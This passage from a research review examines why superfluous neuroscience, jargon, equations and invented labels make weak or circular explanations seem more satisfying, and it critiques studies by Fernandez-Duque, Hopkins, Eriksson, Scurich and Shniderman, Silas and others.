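| 3 (96 students) | Neuroscience over hard science | 0.33 | 0.11 to 0.55 | 0.08 |
| 3 | Neuroscience over social science | 0.53 | 0.30 to 0.76 | 0.18 |
| 3 | Hard science over social science | 0.20 | 0.02 to 0.38 | 0.05 |
| 4 (108 students) | Neuroscience over hard science | 0.36 | 0.17 to 0.55 | 0.12 |
| 4 | Neuroscience over social science | 0.29 | 0.11 to 0.47 | 0.09 |
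| 4 | Hard science over social science | −0.07 | −0.25 to 0.11 | 0.01 |

Every student saw every type of sentence, so these effect sizes are not comparable with Hedges' *g* from between-subjects studies.

The second experiment can also be used to estimate how much an extra sentence raises ratings, whatever its subject. Adding social science raised ratings by 0.18 points and adding neuroscience raised them by 0.48, so a little over a third of the neuroscience effect might come from the added length. This estimate is imprecise, but it is fairly close to the half implied by the length experiment.

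### Is prestige enough?

The students also rated nine disciplines for scientific rigour, social prestige and the gap in knowledge between experts and laypeople. They admired the natural sciences far more than the social sciences, and neuroscience slightly more than the other natural sciences. If prestige drove the effect, hard science sentences should have clearly outperformed social science ones. Averaged over the last two experiments, they did so by only about 0.06 points, while neuroscience sentences outperformed hard science ones by about 0.35.

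Fernandez-Duque and colleagues concluded that people treat the brain as the best explanation of the mind, so a sentence about the brain sounds like an explanation even when it explains nothing. In a later chapter, *Lay Theories of the Mind/Brain Relationship and the Allure of Neuroscience* (2017), Fernandez-Duque suggested that this might be one case of a general preference for reductive explanations.

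The students' scores on reasoning tests also suggest that neuroscience influenced them because they believed brain activity explains behaviour, and not just because they were careless. In the second experiment, students who did better on tests of analytical thinking were better at telling good explanations from circular ones. But across the four experiments, such students were hardly any less influenced by neuroscience. Even a careful reader with that belief has no reason to ignore a sentence about the brain.

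A weakness of these experiments is that the sentences differed in relevance as well as in discipline. The brain sentences usually named an area involved in the task, but some of the others were much less relevant, such as one that offered quantum mechanics as a framework for interpreting findings about religious belief. Readers may have rated those explanations lower because they seemed off topic.

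The team asked 39 other students to judge the added sentences in isolation. The students rated the hard science sentences at least as highly as the neuroscience ones (5.03 and 4.57 out of 7), so the hard science sentences weren't badly written. But students who saw only the added sentences couldn't judge whether they fit the findings they were supposed to explain.

Fernandez-Duque and colleagues accept that relevance matters, and argue that people who see the brain as the engine of the mind will find neuroscience more relevant. That is plausible, but it makes their account hard to distinguish from the simpler idea that readers prefer sentences that stay on the subject. The psychological padding in the length experiment is a fairer comparison, because psychology is at least as close to the subject as neuroscience. Explanations with neuroscience still scored higher than those with psychological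 padding, but by only 0.23 points.

### Does the appeal come from dualism?

Hook and Farah found that dualists were no more impressed by brain images than other people were. Fernandez-Duque and colleagues found no link between the effect of brain sentences and agreement with statements such as "the mind and the brain are the same thing". These results count against a simple version of the dualist account, in which people who say that the mind is separate from the body find neuroscience especially persuasive. They also count against the engine-of-mind account, since people who say that the mind *is* the brain should presumably give brain sentences more weight.

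Sandoboe and Berent (2021), in *The seductive allure of the brain*, propose that the dualism behind the effect is an intuition, which people may have without endorsing it. People with this intuition find it slightly disturbing that an immaterial thought could move a physical hand. The discomfort disappears if the brain moved the hand, because then one part of the body acted on another. If this is right, people should prefer brain information more strongly for "epistemic" traits, which concern what people know and think, than for sensations, which people associate with the eyes, ears and skin.

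Participants in their experiments acted as clinicians and compared a brain test with an equally informative behavioural test. In an example Berent gives in Scientific American's *People Love the Brain for the Wrong Reasons*, a patient who may have autism watches a video in which Bob moves Jane's keys while she isn't looking. The clinician wants to know whether the patient is surprised when Jane searches where she left them. An eye tracker can detect this surprise from a long stare, and a brain monitor from a spike in activity. People preferred the brain test. When the symptom was distraction by noise, which is a matter of sensation, this preference was much weaker.

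In the other experiments, people perceived epistemic traits as less material, and the less material a trait seemed, the more it surprised them and the more they preferred the brain test.

This pattern matches the prediction, but it could have another explanation. Eye movements show fairly directly that a noise has distracted someone, but less directly what that person believes. People may have preferred the brain test for thoughts because they doubted that behaviour could reveal thoughts, even though they were told the tests were equivalent. Traits that seem immaterial probably also seem hard to observe, so the link between the two judgments doesn't show which explanation is right.

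The participants also chose between diagnostic tests and did not rate circular explanations. These experiments make dualism a plausible contributor to the preference for circular brain explanations. *Are You a Closet Dualist?*, a 2025 paper, overstates this result by citing them as showing that the preference arises from dualism.

Dualism and the engine-of-mind account may also be compatible. Valtonen, Ahn and Cimpian (2021) report in *Neurodualism* that people commonly regard the mind and brain as distinct but assume that the brain affects the mind more than the reverse. Someone who thinks this way is a dualist who also sees the brain as the engine of the mind. A questionnaire that sorts people by whether they separate mind from brain would therefore not identify the people who find brain explanations most appealing.

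### Nonsense equations

Irrelevant content can impress people even when it isn't neuroscience. Kimmo Eriksson, who had moved from pure mathematics to social science, suspected that researchers in his new field admired mathematics without always understanding it. He tested this in *The nonsense math effect* (2012) on 200 American Mechanical Turk users with postgraduate degrees.

Each person judged the quality of the research in two real abstracts, one about food sharing among the Meriam people of the Torres Strait and the other about how a criminal record affects job applications. Eriksson added a sentence to one of the abstracts, chosen at random. The sentence described a mathematical model of "sequential effects" and gave an equation adapted from an unrelated paper on reaction times. The symbols in the equation didn't correspond to anything in either abstract.

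On a scale from 0 to 100, the abstract with the equation scored 4.7 points higher on average (95% interval about 1.8 to 7.6). The advantage was 6.6 points among people with degrees in the humanities or social science and 13.9 among those with degrees in other fields, such as education. People with degrees in mathematics, science or technology showed no such preference (−1.3 points). Reading more research reports did not reduce the effect.

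Eriksson did not test an irrelevant sentence without mathematics, so the experiment has the same gap that Neuroskeptic found in the brain study. Length alone is unlikely to explain the result, because the effect differed between fields and a longer abstract should have appealed to scientists too. But the fields may have differed in more than mathematical training.

Eriksson's result suggests that prestige can raise ratings, whereas Fernandez-Duque's comparison of brain sentences with hard science suggests that it has little effect. The results may conflict because the two studies asked different questions. Eriksson asked about the quality of the research, and an equation can make researchers look more skilled. The students in Fernandez-Duque's study judged how well a text explained a psychological finding, and an unrelated formula doesn't obviously help with that.

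### A name as an explanation

Even a made-up word can make an explanation more satisfying. In a play by Molière, a candidate doctor explains that opium puts people to sleep because it has a "dormitive virtue", and the examiners applaud. Giffin, Wilkenfeld and Lombrozo (2017), in *The explanatory effect of a label*, tested whether ordinary readers also find such explanations satisfying.

In one of their stories, Randy takes an expensive painting from his office after a co-worker jokingly tells him to. Some participants read that Randy has a tendency to imitate others and obey commands. Others read that he has "Depathapy, a tendency to imitate others and obey commands" (slightly shortened here). The researchers had invented the name, so it carried no information. In a second experiment, both versions called the tendency a "condition", and in a third, both also said that the condition caused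 the behaviour. Participants rated their satisfaction from 1 to 7:

| Wording in both versions | With the name | Without the name | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Tendency" | 4.40 | 3.40 | 1.00 |
| "Condition" | 4.39 | 3.58 | 0.81 |
| "Condition" that causes the behaviour | 4.08 | 3.74 | 0.34 |

The one-point difference in the first experiment is about half a standard deviation. Aslanov, Sudorgina and Kotov replicated the effect in *The Explanatory Effect of a Label* (2022).

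Giffin and colleagues conclude that a name leads people to infer a hidden cause, so the name adds less when the text states that there is one. The third experiment only partly fits this idea. If the stated cause had supplied what the name usually implies, ratings for explanations without the name should have risen toward the others. Instead, the gap narrowed mostly because ratings fell for explanations with the name. Different people took part in each experiment, so some of that shift could be due to chance.

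Familiarity may also matter. Hemmatian and Sloman, in *Explaining without Information*, found that people rate an explanation less favourably when its label isn't in common use, whether or not the explanation contains real information. This could give brain terms an advantage over the name of an invented syndrome, because readers see brain terms more often.

Sentences about the brain could work like the name Depathapy, by suggesting a hidden cause. Weisberg and colleagues considered a similar idea in 2015. They noticed that neuroscience seemed to help more when the text presented it as a cause, for example by saying that the parietal lobe "governed" babies' expectations. It seemed to help less in an item that mentioned the frontal lobes in a separate sentence, and several participants complained that this explanation never connected the brain area to the finding.

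But most of the sentences Fernandez-Duque and colleagues wrote were also separate and reported only that a brain area was active or important for a task, and they still raised ratings. Readers evidently don't need to be told that the brain is a cause. They may infer it, as Giffin's participants apparently did from a name.

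## Do people prefer lower-level explanations in every science?

People probably don't prefer lower-level explanations in every science. In the main experiment, adding irrelevant information from a more basic science raised the average ratings of explanations in five sciences but lowered them in a sixth. The clearest rise was in psychology, where the added information was about the brain. Other researchers have since failed to reproduce the general preference, so the evidence for it is weaker than for the effect of adding sentences about the brain.

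### Six sciences in order

Hopkins, Weisberg and Taylor, in *Examining the Specificity of the Seductive Allure Effect*, tested whether the effect of brain sentences is one case of a general liking for reductive explanations. They used six sciences arranged in a hierarchy. Physics is at the bottom, followed by chemistry, biology, neuroscience, psychology and social science. Each science is most directly explainable through the one below it. For example, social science deals with groups of people, so the psychology of individuals can explain some of its findings. (This is a conference paper on the work that the three published in the journal *Cognition* in 2016.)

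According to Ammerman's article for the University of Pennsylvania's news site, the team ordered the fields by which ones cited each other most. Hopkins called the choice "partly intuitive".

In *People's explanatory preferences for scientific phenomena*, the same researchers illustrate reduction with atoms and molecules. Atoms could exist without molecules, but not the other way around. If we can restate an explanation about molecules in terms of atoms without losing anything, we have reduced it from chemistry to physics.

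The 2016 experiment compared two kinds of explanation. A horizontal explanation uses only the science that the phenomenon belongs to, while a reductive one also includes information from the science below. Physics has no science below it, so its reductive explanations included smaller particles or more basic forces, such as the vibration of molecules in an explanation involving friction.

### Why do lizards bob their heads at other males?

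One of the biology items is about male anole lizards, which bob their heads to attract females. They also bob faster when they see another male, even if no females are around. The four explanations of this run roughly as follows:

| | Biology only | With irrelevant chemistry |
|---|---|---|
| Good explanation | Males are territorial and compete for females. They see other males as a threat and bob their heads as a sign of aggression. | The same, plus a sentence saying that aggressive behaviour is associated with high levels of testosterone and similar hormones. |
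| Bad explanation | Males are looking for mates. They notice other males and bob their heads more, which is common in the mating season. | The same, plus the same sentence about hormones. |

The full versions without chemistry also contain filler saying that head-bobbing is typical of the species. The team left this out when they added the hormones, so that the four versions of an item never differed by more than four words. Length therefore can't explain a difference in ratings, whereas it could in the 2008 text study.

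The lizard item has a different flaw. The bad explanation never mentions aggression, the real reason for the behaviour, but the sentence about hormones does. A reader who makes the connection learns something useful and could sensibly give a higher rating. Experts had confirmed that the bad explanations explained nothing and that the reductive information added nothing, but they may have overlooked what a reader could infer from that information.

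### What happened in each science

The team wrote 24 items, four for each science. After excluding people who failed attention checks, they had ratings from 147 Mechanical Turk workers and 112 psychology students. Each person rated the quality of 12 explanations from −3 to +3, one good and one bad from each science. About half the participants saw only horizontal explanations and the rest saw only reductive ones, so no participant could compare the two kinds.

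Reductive explanations had an average rating of 1.26 and horizontal ones 1.04. The difference of 0.22 points is about an eighth of a standard deviation, and almost the same as the effect of neuroscience in the 2015 experiment that controlled for length. The 95% interval around the estimated effect runs from 0.02 to 0.42 points, so it barely excludes zero. The quality of the explanation mattered far more, with good explanations averaging 1.76 and bad ones 0.53. People preferred the good ones in all six sciences.

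| Topic of the explanation | Source of the irrelevant information | Effect on ratings |
|---|---|---|
| Social science | Psychology | −0.23 |
| Psychology | Neuroscience | +0.43 |
| Neuroscience | Biology | A rise, not quite significant |
| Biology | Chemistry | A rise, not quite significant |
| Chemistry | Physics | A rise, not quite significant |
| Physics | Smaller particles or more basic forces | A rise, not quite significant |

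The overall average implies that the four non-significant rises averaged about 0.28 points. Psychology's rise was larger, but its 95% interval runs from 0.12 to 0.71, so the difference could easily be due to chance. Hopkins and colleagues describe the preference as strongest for psychology and neuroscience. That is true of the averages, but among neighbouring sciences the effect differed significantly only between psychology and social science.

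The rises in five of the six sciences are also weaker evidence than they seem, because the same people rated all six. If the group given reductive explanations happened to rate more generously, its ratings would have been higher in every science. The fall in social science is some evidence against this.

As in 2008, irrelevant information seemed to help bad explanations most. Among the Mechanical Turk workers, it raised the ratings of bad explanations from 0.52 to 0.99 and those of good ones only from 1.71 to 1.80. Among the students, its effect did not differ significantly between good and bad explanations. Few of the participants probably had advanced scientific training. *Does expertise moderate the seductive allure of reductive explanations?* (2019) examined the question in 580 people who did.

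### The exception of social science

Ammerman reported that the bias appeared "across all sciences", but in the conference paper, social science explanations did worse when they included psychology. Hopkins and colleagues suggest that people are reluctant to accept explanations at the level of the person, which would fit earlier evidence that the public has a poor opinion of psychology.

Their own data make it hard to accept that people were responding to a field's reputation. They asked participants to rate each field's rigour, prestige and expertise, as Fernandez-Duque and colleagues had done, and psychology scored higher than social science on the three questions combined. If reputation explained the effect, adding psychology should have raised the ratings of the social science explanations.

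Neuroscience scored highest, above even physics, which makes it harder to tell whether brain information appeals to people because it is reductive or because they admire the field. In the rest of the hierarchy, the more basic sciences also scored higher, so reputation could explain those rises in ratings too. Social science was the only case in which the lower-level information came from a better-regarded field and still reduced ratings.

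### Which level do people choose for themselves?

The 2016 experiment only added information from one level down, so it couldn't show whether people would prefer an even lower level. In a 2018 follow-up, the team let people choose. They gave 40 students and 42 Mechanical Turk workers descriptions of phenomena from the earlier experiment, without explanations. They left out physics because no science lies below it.

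One description was about word association. When people respond very quickly to a word, they tend to say one that sounds similar, but after a short delay they are more likely to say one with a similar meaning. Participants read this and marked which of six methods could help scientists find out why. Each method stood for one science:

- analysing atomic structure (physics)
- analysing chemical composition (chemistry)
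- analysing tissue samples (biology)
- analysing neural activity (neuroscience)
- analysing human behaviour (psychology)
- analysing society-level statistics (social science)

Anyone who marked more than one method then chose the best.

When people could choose as many methods as they liked, they chose methods from the phenomenon's own science and from lower sciences about equally often (46% and 45% of choices). As the single best method, they preferred one from the phenomenon's own science (58%) to one from a lower science (39%), and they rarely chose one from a higher science (3%). Where the option existed, they chose a method one level down as the best on 31% of trials, two levels down on 6% and three levels down on 1%, so they evidently don't think physics is the best way to explain everything.

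These results may be compatible with a preference for reductive explanations, although they look inconsistent with one and the researchers attribute the difference to the change of method. The reductive explanations in the 2016 experiment kept nearly all of the horizontal explanation and added to it. Someone who thinks that biology is the best way to study lizards, and that chemistry can contribute something, would rate an explanation using both above one using biology alone, and still choose biology as the best method.

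Psychology stood out only a little. On the question about the best method, the odds of choosing the science one level down were about one and a half times as high for psychology as for the average science, excluding the neuroscience items. On the question about all useful methods, psychology did not differ from the other sciences. People marked psychology's method as useful more often than any other, and they were generally happy to use it for social science questions. This is further evidence against the idea that they dislike explanations about people.

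Neuroscience stood out more clearly. People chose analysing neural activity as the best method 30% of the time, more often than any other method. The questions came from five sciences in roughly equal numbers, so someone who always matched the method to the topic would have chosen it about 20% of the time. For neuroscience questions, people chose the method from the science one level below in only 1% of trials. The wording may explain this, since "analysing tissue samples" doesn't sound like a good way to study a working brain.

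The researchers also dropped the lizard item from this analysis because people responded to it differently from the other biology items. They suspect the difference arose because the item describes the behaviour of a whole animal, as a psychology item might. In the 2016 experiment, biology was the only science besides psychology in which irrelevant information significantly raised ratings of bad explanations. The lizard item may have contributed to that result, so some of the evidence from biology may really be about explanations of behaviour.

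### A general preference or something about the brain?

The two accounts fit different results:

| Result | People like reductive explanations | The brain has a special appeal |
|---|---|---|
| Irrelevant information raised ratings in physics, chemistry, biology and neuroscience | Fits | Does not explain it |
| The largest rise was in psychology | Does not predict it | Fits, but the difference may be chance |
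| Psychology lowered the ratings of social science explanations | Conflicts | Does not explain it |
| People chose neuroscience most often as the best method | Does not predict it | Fits |
| Neuroscience helped psychology explanations more than genetics or physics did | Fits if people want the science one level down | Fits |

The last result comes from experiments by Fernandez-Duque and colleagues, who took it as support for the "engine of the mind" account. The 2018 study suggests another reading, that people prefer explanations from the science immediately below, which for psychology is neuroscience. Genetics, biochemistry and physics are several steps below psychology, and people rarely choose a science that far down. Social science is above psychology, and people rarely choose a higher science at all. This preference would therefore favour brain sentences over both alternatives.

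Researchers could separate the two accounts by adding irrelevant neuroscience to explanations in social science, where psychology is one level down and neuroscience is two. The neuroscience should raise ratings more than psychology does if the brain has a special appeal, and less if people just want the next level down. The closest existing evidence is that people rarely chose neuroscience as the best method for social science questions, although the researchers had expected them to be drawn to it. The brain's appeal may therefore be limited to questions about individual minds.

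A bigger problem for the general account is that its main result may not be reliable, since Wilson and colleagues and a Stanford student failed to replicate it. These failures aren't very surprising, because the original interval nearly included zero. A small general preference may still exist, but it is currently too uncertain to explain the better-established effect.

### When does a lower level explain something?

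Preferring lower-level explanations is often sensible. Weisberg told Ammerman that explaining how a car works eventually requires describing how its parts work together. The same is true of some psychological findings. People see colours poorly in dim light because the eye's cone cells, which make colour vision possible, need more light than its rod cells do. Knowing this fact about cells lets us understand why the finding occurs and what would change it.

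Other lower-level facts only rename the phenomenon. Meyer and Keil (2024), in *Circular but Suggestive*, compared three ways of completing the sentence "Vocal cords change pitch by…":

| Type | How vocal cords change pitch |
|---|---|
| Circular, same level | They make the voice sound higher or lower. |
| Circular, lower level | They change the frequency of vibrations passing through the air. |
| Mechanism | Muscles in the throat stretch or shorten them. |

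The second version only restates the change in pitch in the language of physics, since changing pitch means changing the frequency of vibrations in the air. Only the third explains how the cords change the pitch.

Meyer and Keil gave 260 people similar sentences about vocal cords, refrigerators, pupils and liquid crystal displays, and asked them to rate on a 100-point scale how much insight each offered. The lower-level circular sentences scored about 12 points higher than the ordinary circular ones, and those that gave a real mechanism scored about 20 points higher. Renaming the phenomenon in lower-level terms therefore raised ratings about 60% as much as giving a mechanism did. Each explanation was a single sentence, so people could not have lost track of the circularity in a long paragraph.

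The two researchers don't think people were simply fooled. Someone who reads that vocal cords change the frequency of vibrations learns to look for a mechanism that could make the air vibrate faster or slower. In a second study with 89 people, those who found a lower-level circular sentence more insightful also tended to say that it narrowed down the possible mechanisms (*r* = 0.50) and would help them search for more information (*r* = 0.42). People who said they already knew what the sentence told them found it no less insightful.

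This is weak support, because people who give high ratings on one question often give high ratings on the next. Only 32 of the 178 ratings came from people who already knew the content, and nobody checked whether the sentences helped anyone find the mechanism.

A hint about the right level can also be wrong. A refrigerator cools air by slowing the movement of air particles, but Meyer and Keil point out that thinking about individual particles is of little use for understanding the machine. The brain sentence in the curse of knowledge item likewise directs readers away from the real mechanism.

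Headlines that something "literally changes your brain" are even less informative. Hopkins notes that everything we do changes the brain in some way, and according to the linguistics blog Language Log, even a fleeting memory must do so. Such headlines would be informative only if they included what changed and how that affected behaviour.

Readers may accept such statements because they assume that an unfamiliar term stands for the missing mechanism. Cruz and Lombrozo, in *How laypeople evaluate scientific explanations containing jargon*, found evidence for this in nine experiments with 6,698 people. In one of their circular explanations, burning scented candles can change "base excision repair mechanisms" and so lead to bladder cancer. The explanation leaves out what the smoke does to these mechanisms and why that would cause cancer.

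In Cruz and Lombrozo's first experiment, adding jargon raised satisfaction with circular explanations by 0.68 points, a little over a third of a standard deviation. Replacing ordinary words with jargon, while keeping the length the same, raised it by 0.40 points. For complete explanations, adding jargon did not raise satisfaction, and replacing ordinary words with jargon lowered it by 0.39 points. Readers also said that circular explanations had fewer gaps when they contained jargon, even when the terms were invented. This fits Giffin and colleagues' suggestion that a made-up name leads readers to infer a hidden cause.

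The illusion weakened when people had to use the explanation. In one experiment, jargon gave circular explanations less of an advantage after participants tried to answer a follow-up question that required information found only in the complete explanation. In another, satisfaction with the circular explanation containing jargon fell by 0.42 points after people tried to write their own explanation of the phenomenon.

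Reduction is also harder in psychology than in chemistry. According to *People's explanatory preferences for scientific phenomena*, a molecule consists of atoms by definition, but scientists have no agreed laws for translating thoughts and intentions into neural activity. A fact about the brain is therefore less likely to fully explain a psychological finding than a fact about atoms is to fully explain a chemical one. Yet irrelevant lower-level information raised ratings most in psychology.

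## Which readers are swayed, and does it change what they believe?

Long training in neuroscience seems to protect readers from being swayed by superfluous neuroscience, but researchers have found few other traits that do. Readers who are swayed mostly feel that they understand more, and there is little evidence that their beliefs or plans change. Liking or disliking a study's conclusion can affect how readers judge the study more than adding neuroscience usually does.

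### How far does expertise protect?

The experts in the 2008 study did not rate explanations higher when they mentioned the brain. In the online study by Väth and colleagues, the effect of mentioning the brain shrank as expertise increased and reversed among neuroscientists.

A little knowledge seems to help much less. The students in the 2008 study still preferred explanations with sentences about the brain after they had taken a course in cognitive neuroscience. Fernandez-Duque and colleagues recruited students from an introductory psychology course and from a course in physiological psychology, which covers the biology of behaviour. Both groups responded similarly to superfluous neuroscience. But only 27 of the 91 students in the first experiment came from the physiological course, so the researchers could easily have missed a modest difference.

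Experts might also resist irrelevant information in their own field but accept it elsewhere. Hopkins, Weisberg and Taylor designed their 2019 study of people with advanced scientific training around this possibility. The experts in the brain sentence studies all judged explanations close to their own subject, so their resistance is weak evidence of how a neuroscientist would react to irrelevant chemistry in an explanation of lizard behaviour.

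A German study of hiring produced a result that expertise doesn't explain well. *Einsatz und Auswahl von Persönlichkeitstests in der Personalauswahl und die Research-Practice Gap* (Diekmann, 2019) reprints an experiment that Diekmann and two co-authors first published in 2015. They suspected that publishers of personality tests could make a test more attractive to employers by linking it to neuroscience. To find out, they wrote two flyers for an invented test, one with made-up neuroscience and one without. The neuroscience flyer included an fMRI image from an unrelated experiment on finger movements.

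The flyers went to business students, psychology students and personnel staff at German savings banks. Contrary to what the researchers expected, people rated the test lower when the flyer mentioned neuroscience. Ratings fell most among the personnel staff and least among the psychology students.

Knowledge of the brain doesn't seem to explain the resistance, since the psychology students probably knew the most about it but weren't the most critical. Perhaps the personnel staff treated the neuroscience as sales talk. They were judging a product someone wanted to sell them, while participants in the 2008 text study read that the findings came from solid research. The staff may also have felt that a brain-based test was inappropriate for job applicants. The flyer combined text with an image, so it's unclear which people disliked.

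In later experiments with similar flyers, Diekmann and other colleagues varied whether the test sorted people into types or placed them on scales, and whether its developers had relied on statistics or theory. Neither change significantly affected the ratings, so people were not simply reacting to any change in the flyer.

### Do careful thinkers resist it?

If superfluous neuroscience sways readers because they don't think carefully about it, people who do think carefully should be less swayed. Fernandez-Duque and colleagues tested this with puzzles in which the first answer that comes to mind is wrong. In one, a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together, and the bat costs $1.00 more than the ball. The ball seems to cost 10 cents, but it costs 5. Most of the students in the first experiment also judged whether conclusions followed from their premises, including absurd conclusions such as that cigarettes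 are good for your health.

Doing well on these tests did not protect students from the appeal of brain sentences. Several other traits have also failed to predict who responds to neuroscience:

| Trait | Result | What the experiments added |
|---|---|---|
| Analytic thinking | Fernandez-Duque and colleagues: no protection | Brain sentences |
| Belief in dualism | Fernandez-Duque and colleagues: no link | Brain sentences |
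| | Hook and Farah: no link | Brain images |
| Belief in free will | Fernandez-Duque and colleagues: no link | Brain sentences |
| Age | Michael and colleagues: no link | Brain images |
| General education | Michael and colleagues: no link | Brain images |
| | *Free Will and the Brain Disease Model of Addiction*: no link | Brain text, images or both |
| Political leaning | Lonergan and colleagues: no link | Irrelevant information from a more basic science |

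Several of these results are less informative than they look, because a trait can't weaken an effect that is barely there. Brain images had almost no effect in the experiments by Michael and colleagues. Lonergan and colleagues examined political leaning, but they did not find that irrelevant information improved ratings.

The results for analytic thinking, dualism and free will are more useful, because the brain sentences in those experiments had a clear effect. With all 385 students, a correlation between a test score and a student's response to neuroscience would have a margin of error of about ±0.1, so analytic thinking probably doesn't give strong protection. However, each student's response is the difference between two averages of a few ratings each, and the noise in such measures makes any real correlation look smaller.

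The evidence on general education is less clear because the online study by Väth and colleagues couldn't separate the effect of schooling from the effect of knowing about the brain.

Less is known about need for cognition, which is how much a person enjoys hard thinking. It is one of the traits that psychologists call thinking dispositions. Rhodes, Rodriguez and Shah (2014) took these dispositions into account, along with readers' scientific reasoning skills and prior beliefs, and still found an effect of irrelevant neuroscience. These differences between readers therefore don't explain the effect, but the study doesn't show whether it is smaller in people who enjoy hard thinking.

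### Readers prefer neuroscience that agrees with them

A reader's opinion on the issue a study addresses may matter more than their general political leaning. Scurich and Shniderman (2014), in *The Selective Allure of Neuroscientific Explanations*, tested whether people judge neuroscience by whether they agree with its conclusion. This would be motivated reasoning, the tendency to accept evidence for what one already believes and look for faults in evidence against it.

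In their first experiment, 150 Americans on Mechanical Turk gave their views on several social issues, including the death penalty. They then read a newspaper article about an invented study in which researchers scanned the brains of violent offenders. Before the scan, some of the offenders had watched a video of an execution by lethal injection, and the others a video of an inmate in solitary confinement.

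The article came in two versions. In one, the scans showed a difference between the groups in the prefrontal cortex, which the lead researcher linked to impulsivity and aggression. The researcher concluded that the death penalty deters crime. In the other, the scans showed no difference, and the researcher concluded that the death penalty does not deter crime. Participants answered ten questions about the study and about neuroscience in general, such as how persuasive the neuroscience was and whether repeating the study would produce the same results.

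Supporters of the death penalty gave higher ratings when the study found a deterrent effect, and opponents gave higher ratings when it didn't (interaction *p* = 0.005). The analysis left out the 25 people with neutral views, but splitting the whole sample in half by attitude gave a similar result.

In the second experiment, 149 new participants read an article about abortion. It described researchers scanning fetuses while playing a sound that causes slight pain in babies. Activity in the parietal lobe supposedly indicated pain. One version reported such activity in the second trimester and quoted a pro-life campaigner saying that abortion at that stage should be illegal. The other reported no such activity and quoted a pro-choice campaigner saying that it should be legal. Again, people rated the neuroscience higher when they liked its conclusion (interaction *p* < 0.001).

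| | Death penalty | Abortion |
|---|---|---|
| Opposed | 56 | 41 |
| Neutral (left out) | 25 | 21 |
| In favour | 69 | 87 |
| Advantage of a welcome result, in standard deviations | about 0.5 | about 0.8 |

The advantages in the last row are estimates from the published test statistics, assuming that each side split evenly between the two versions. They are two to three times as large as the average effect of adding neuroscience in the meta-analysis by Bennett and McLaughlin. The issues here are among the most divisive in American politics, though, and Scurich and Shniderman expect a weaker pattern for less contested ones.

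Every participant read about a brain study, so we can't tell from the experiments whether neuroscience made either conclusion more persuasive. Scurich and Shniderman infer that the public treats neuroscience like any other science, because a well-known 1979 experiment found the same bias when students read ordinary social science about the death penalty. But they didn't compare the two kinds of evidence directly. They could have had another group read that a survey of offenders, instead of brain scans, had led to the same conclusions. The published data don't rule out that opponents of a conclusion would have rejected the survey more firmly than the scans, which would mean that neuroscience made the conclusion somewhat more persuasive to people who didn't want to believe it.

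Readers who disliked the conclusion and gave low ratings may have noticed a real weakness that others overlooked, so they weren't necessarily the biased ones. Prefrontal activity after watching a video is poor evidence about the deterrent effect of executions, regardless of whether the study finds a difference. Scurich and Shniderman mention an earlier finding that people became less selective when told to consider both sides. The same instruction might help readers find this weakness in studies they agree with.

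The researchers asked about attitudes only before people read the article, so they didn't measure whether anyone changed their mind. They point out that people who accept only the studies they agree with have little reason to change their minds.

### A feeling of understanding

The experiment by Rhodes, Rodriguez and Shah suggests that superfluous neuroscience changes readers' sense of understanding. The Neurocritic's *The Smouldering Glances of Neuroscience Information* (2014) reports that readers of articles with irrelevant neuroscience felt they better understood the mechanism behind the behaviour, while their ratings of the scientist rose less.

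Readers who saw the neuroscience reported understanding that was 0.94 standard deviations higher than that of readers who didn't. This means a randomly chosen reader from the first group would report better understanding than one from the second about 75% of the time. Yet the readers who saw the neuroscience were no better at spotting the flaw in the research.

Rhodes and colleagues suggest that this is an illusion of explanatory depth, in which people believe they understand something in more detail than they do. For example, someone may feel sure they know how a zip works until they have to describe how the teeth lock together.

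The flaw-spotting result alone doesn't prove that the understanding was illusory, because a reader can understand a proposed mechanism and still miss a problem in how researchers tested it. The better argument is that the added neuroscience was irrelevant, so readers couldn't learn anything about the mechanism from it. Cruz and Lombrozo also found that people were less satisfied with jargon-filled circular explanations after trying to explain the phenomenon themselves, which fits this account.

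### Does it change what people intend to do?

Few experiments have measured anything beyond ratings. In *The seductive allure of technical language and its effect on covid-19 vaccine*, Silas, Jones and colleagues (2021) asked whether technical wording affects people's intention to get vaccinated. They surveyed 996 unvaccinated adults in the United Kingdom on 16 December 2020, about two weeks after regulators there approved the first covid-19 vaccine.

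Each person read one explanation of how vaccines and herd immunity work. The good explanation said that vaccines trigger an immune response and train the body to recognise the virus. The circular one said that vaccines work because immunised people have the vaccine in their bodies. Each also had a technical version. The technical version of the circular explanation, for instance, said that the vaccine enters the body "subcutaneously or intramuscularly". The technical details were not neuroscience, but they were similarly irrelevant to the quality of the explanation.

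These are average answers on seven-point scales, calculated from the published regression results. On the vaccination question, 4 meant the explanation had made no difference.

| Explanation | How good? | How satisfying? | More likely to get vaccinated? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Good, plain | 6.35 | 5.91 | 5.00 |
| Good, technical | 6.11 | 5.67 | 4.93 |
| Circular, plain | 5.36 | 5.02 | 4.76 |
| Circular, technical | 5.71 | 5.32 | 4.80 |

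Technical language raised ratings of circular explanations by about a quarter of a standard deviation, close to the pooled effect of neuroscience on satisfaction, but lowered ratings of good explanations. Silas and colleagues suggest that months of pandemic news had given the public some expertise, so ordinary readers reacted like the neuroscience experts in the 2008 study.

Clumsy wording may be a simpler reason. The plain version of the good explanation said that vaccines contain "a harmless form of the virus that causes the disease". The technical version said the harmless form of the virus was "from the microorganism" that causes the disease, which is confusing. The team found the same pattern in two sets of texts, so one awkward phrase is unlikely to explain the whole pattern. But technical terms could have made the good explanations harder to follow.

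Technical language had no detectable effect on intentions to get vaccinated. Adding it to circular explanations changed intentions by 0.04 points, with a 95% interval from roughly −0.18 to 0.26. The quality of the explanation mattered slightly. Among people who read plain versions, intentions were 0.24 points higher for those given the good explanation.

Silas and colleagues then looked for an indirect effect in an exploratory analysis. Technical language raised the combined ratings of circular explanations by about 0.65 points, and people whose combined rating was one point higher gave answers about 0.12 points higher on the vaccination question. Multiplying the two gives an indirect effect of 0.08 points (95% interval 0.02 to 0.14). They conclude that technical language can influence vaccination intentions by changing how people rate the explanation.

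The calculation of the indirect effect works only if higher ratings cause stronger intentions. The team randomly assigned people to explanations but not to ratings, so people who already wanted the vaccine may have rated any explanation of it more generously. Participants also answered the vaccination question before they rated the explanation and couldn't go back to change their answer. The indirect effect is therefore weak evidence that wording changed anyone's intentions.

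The survey was also limited as a test of behaviour because it didn't measure intentions before people read the explanation or record who later got vaccinated. Silas and colleagues cite earlier research in which people were more willing to be vaccinated when the text said "influenza vaccination" instead of "flu shot". Technical language may therefore sometimes affect intentions, although that research didn't compare good explanations with circular ones.

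### Does it change beliefs about other people?

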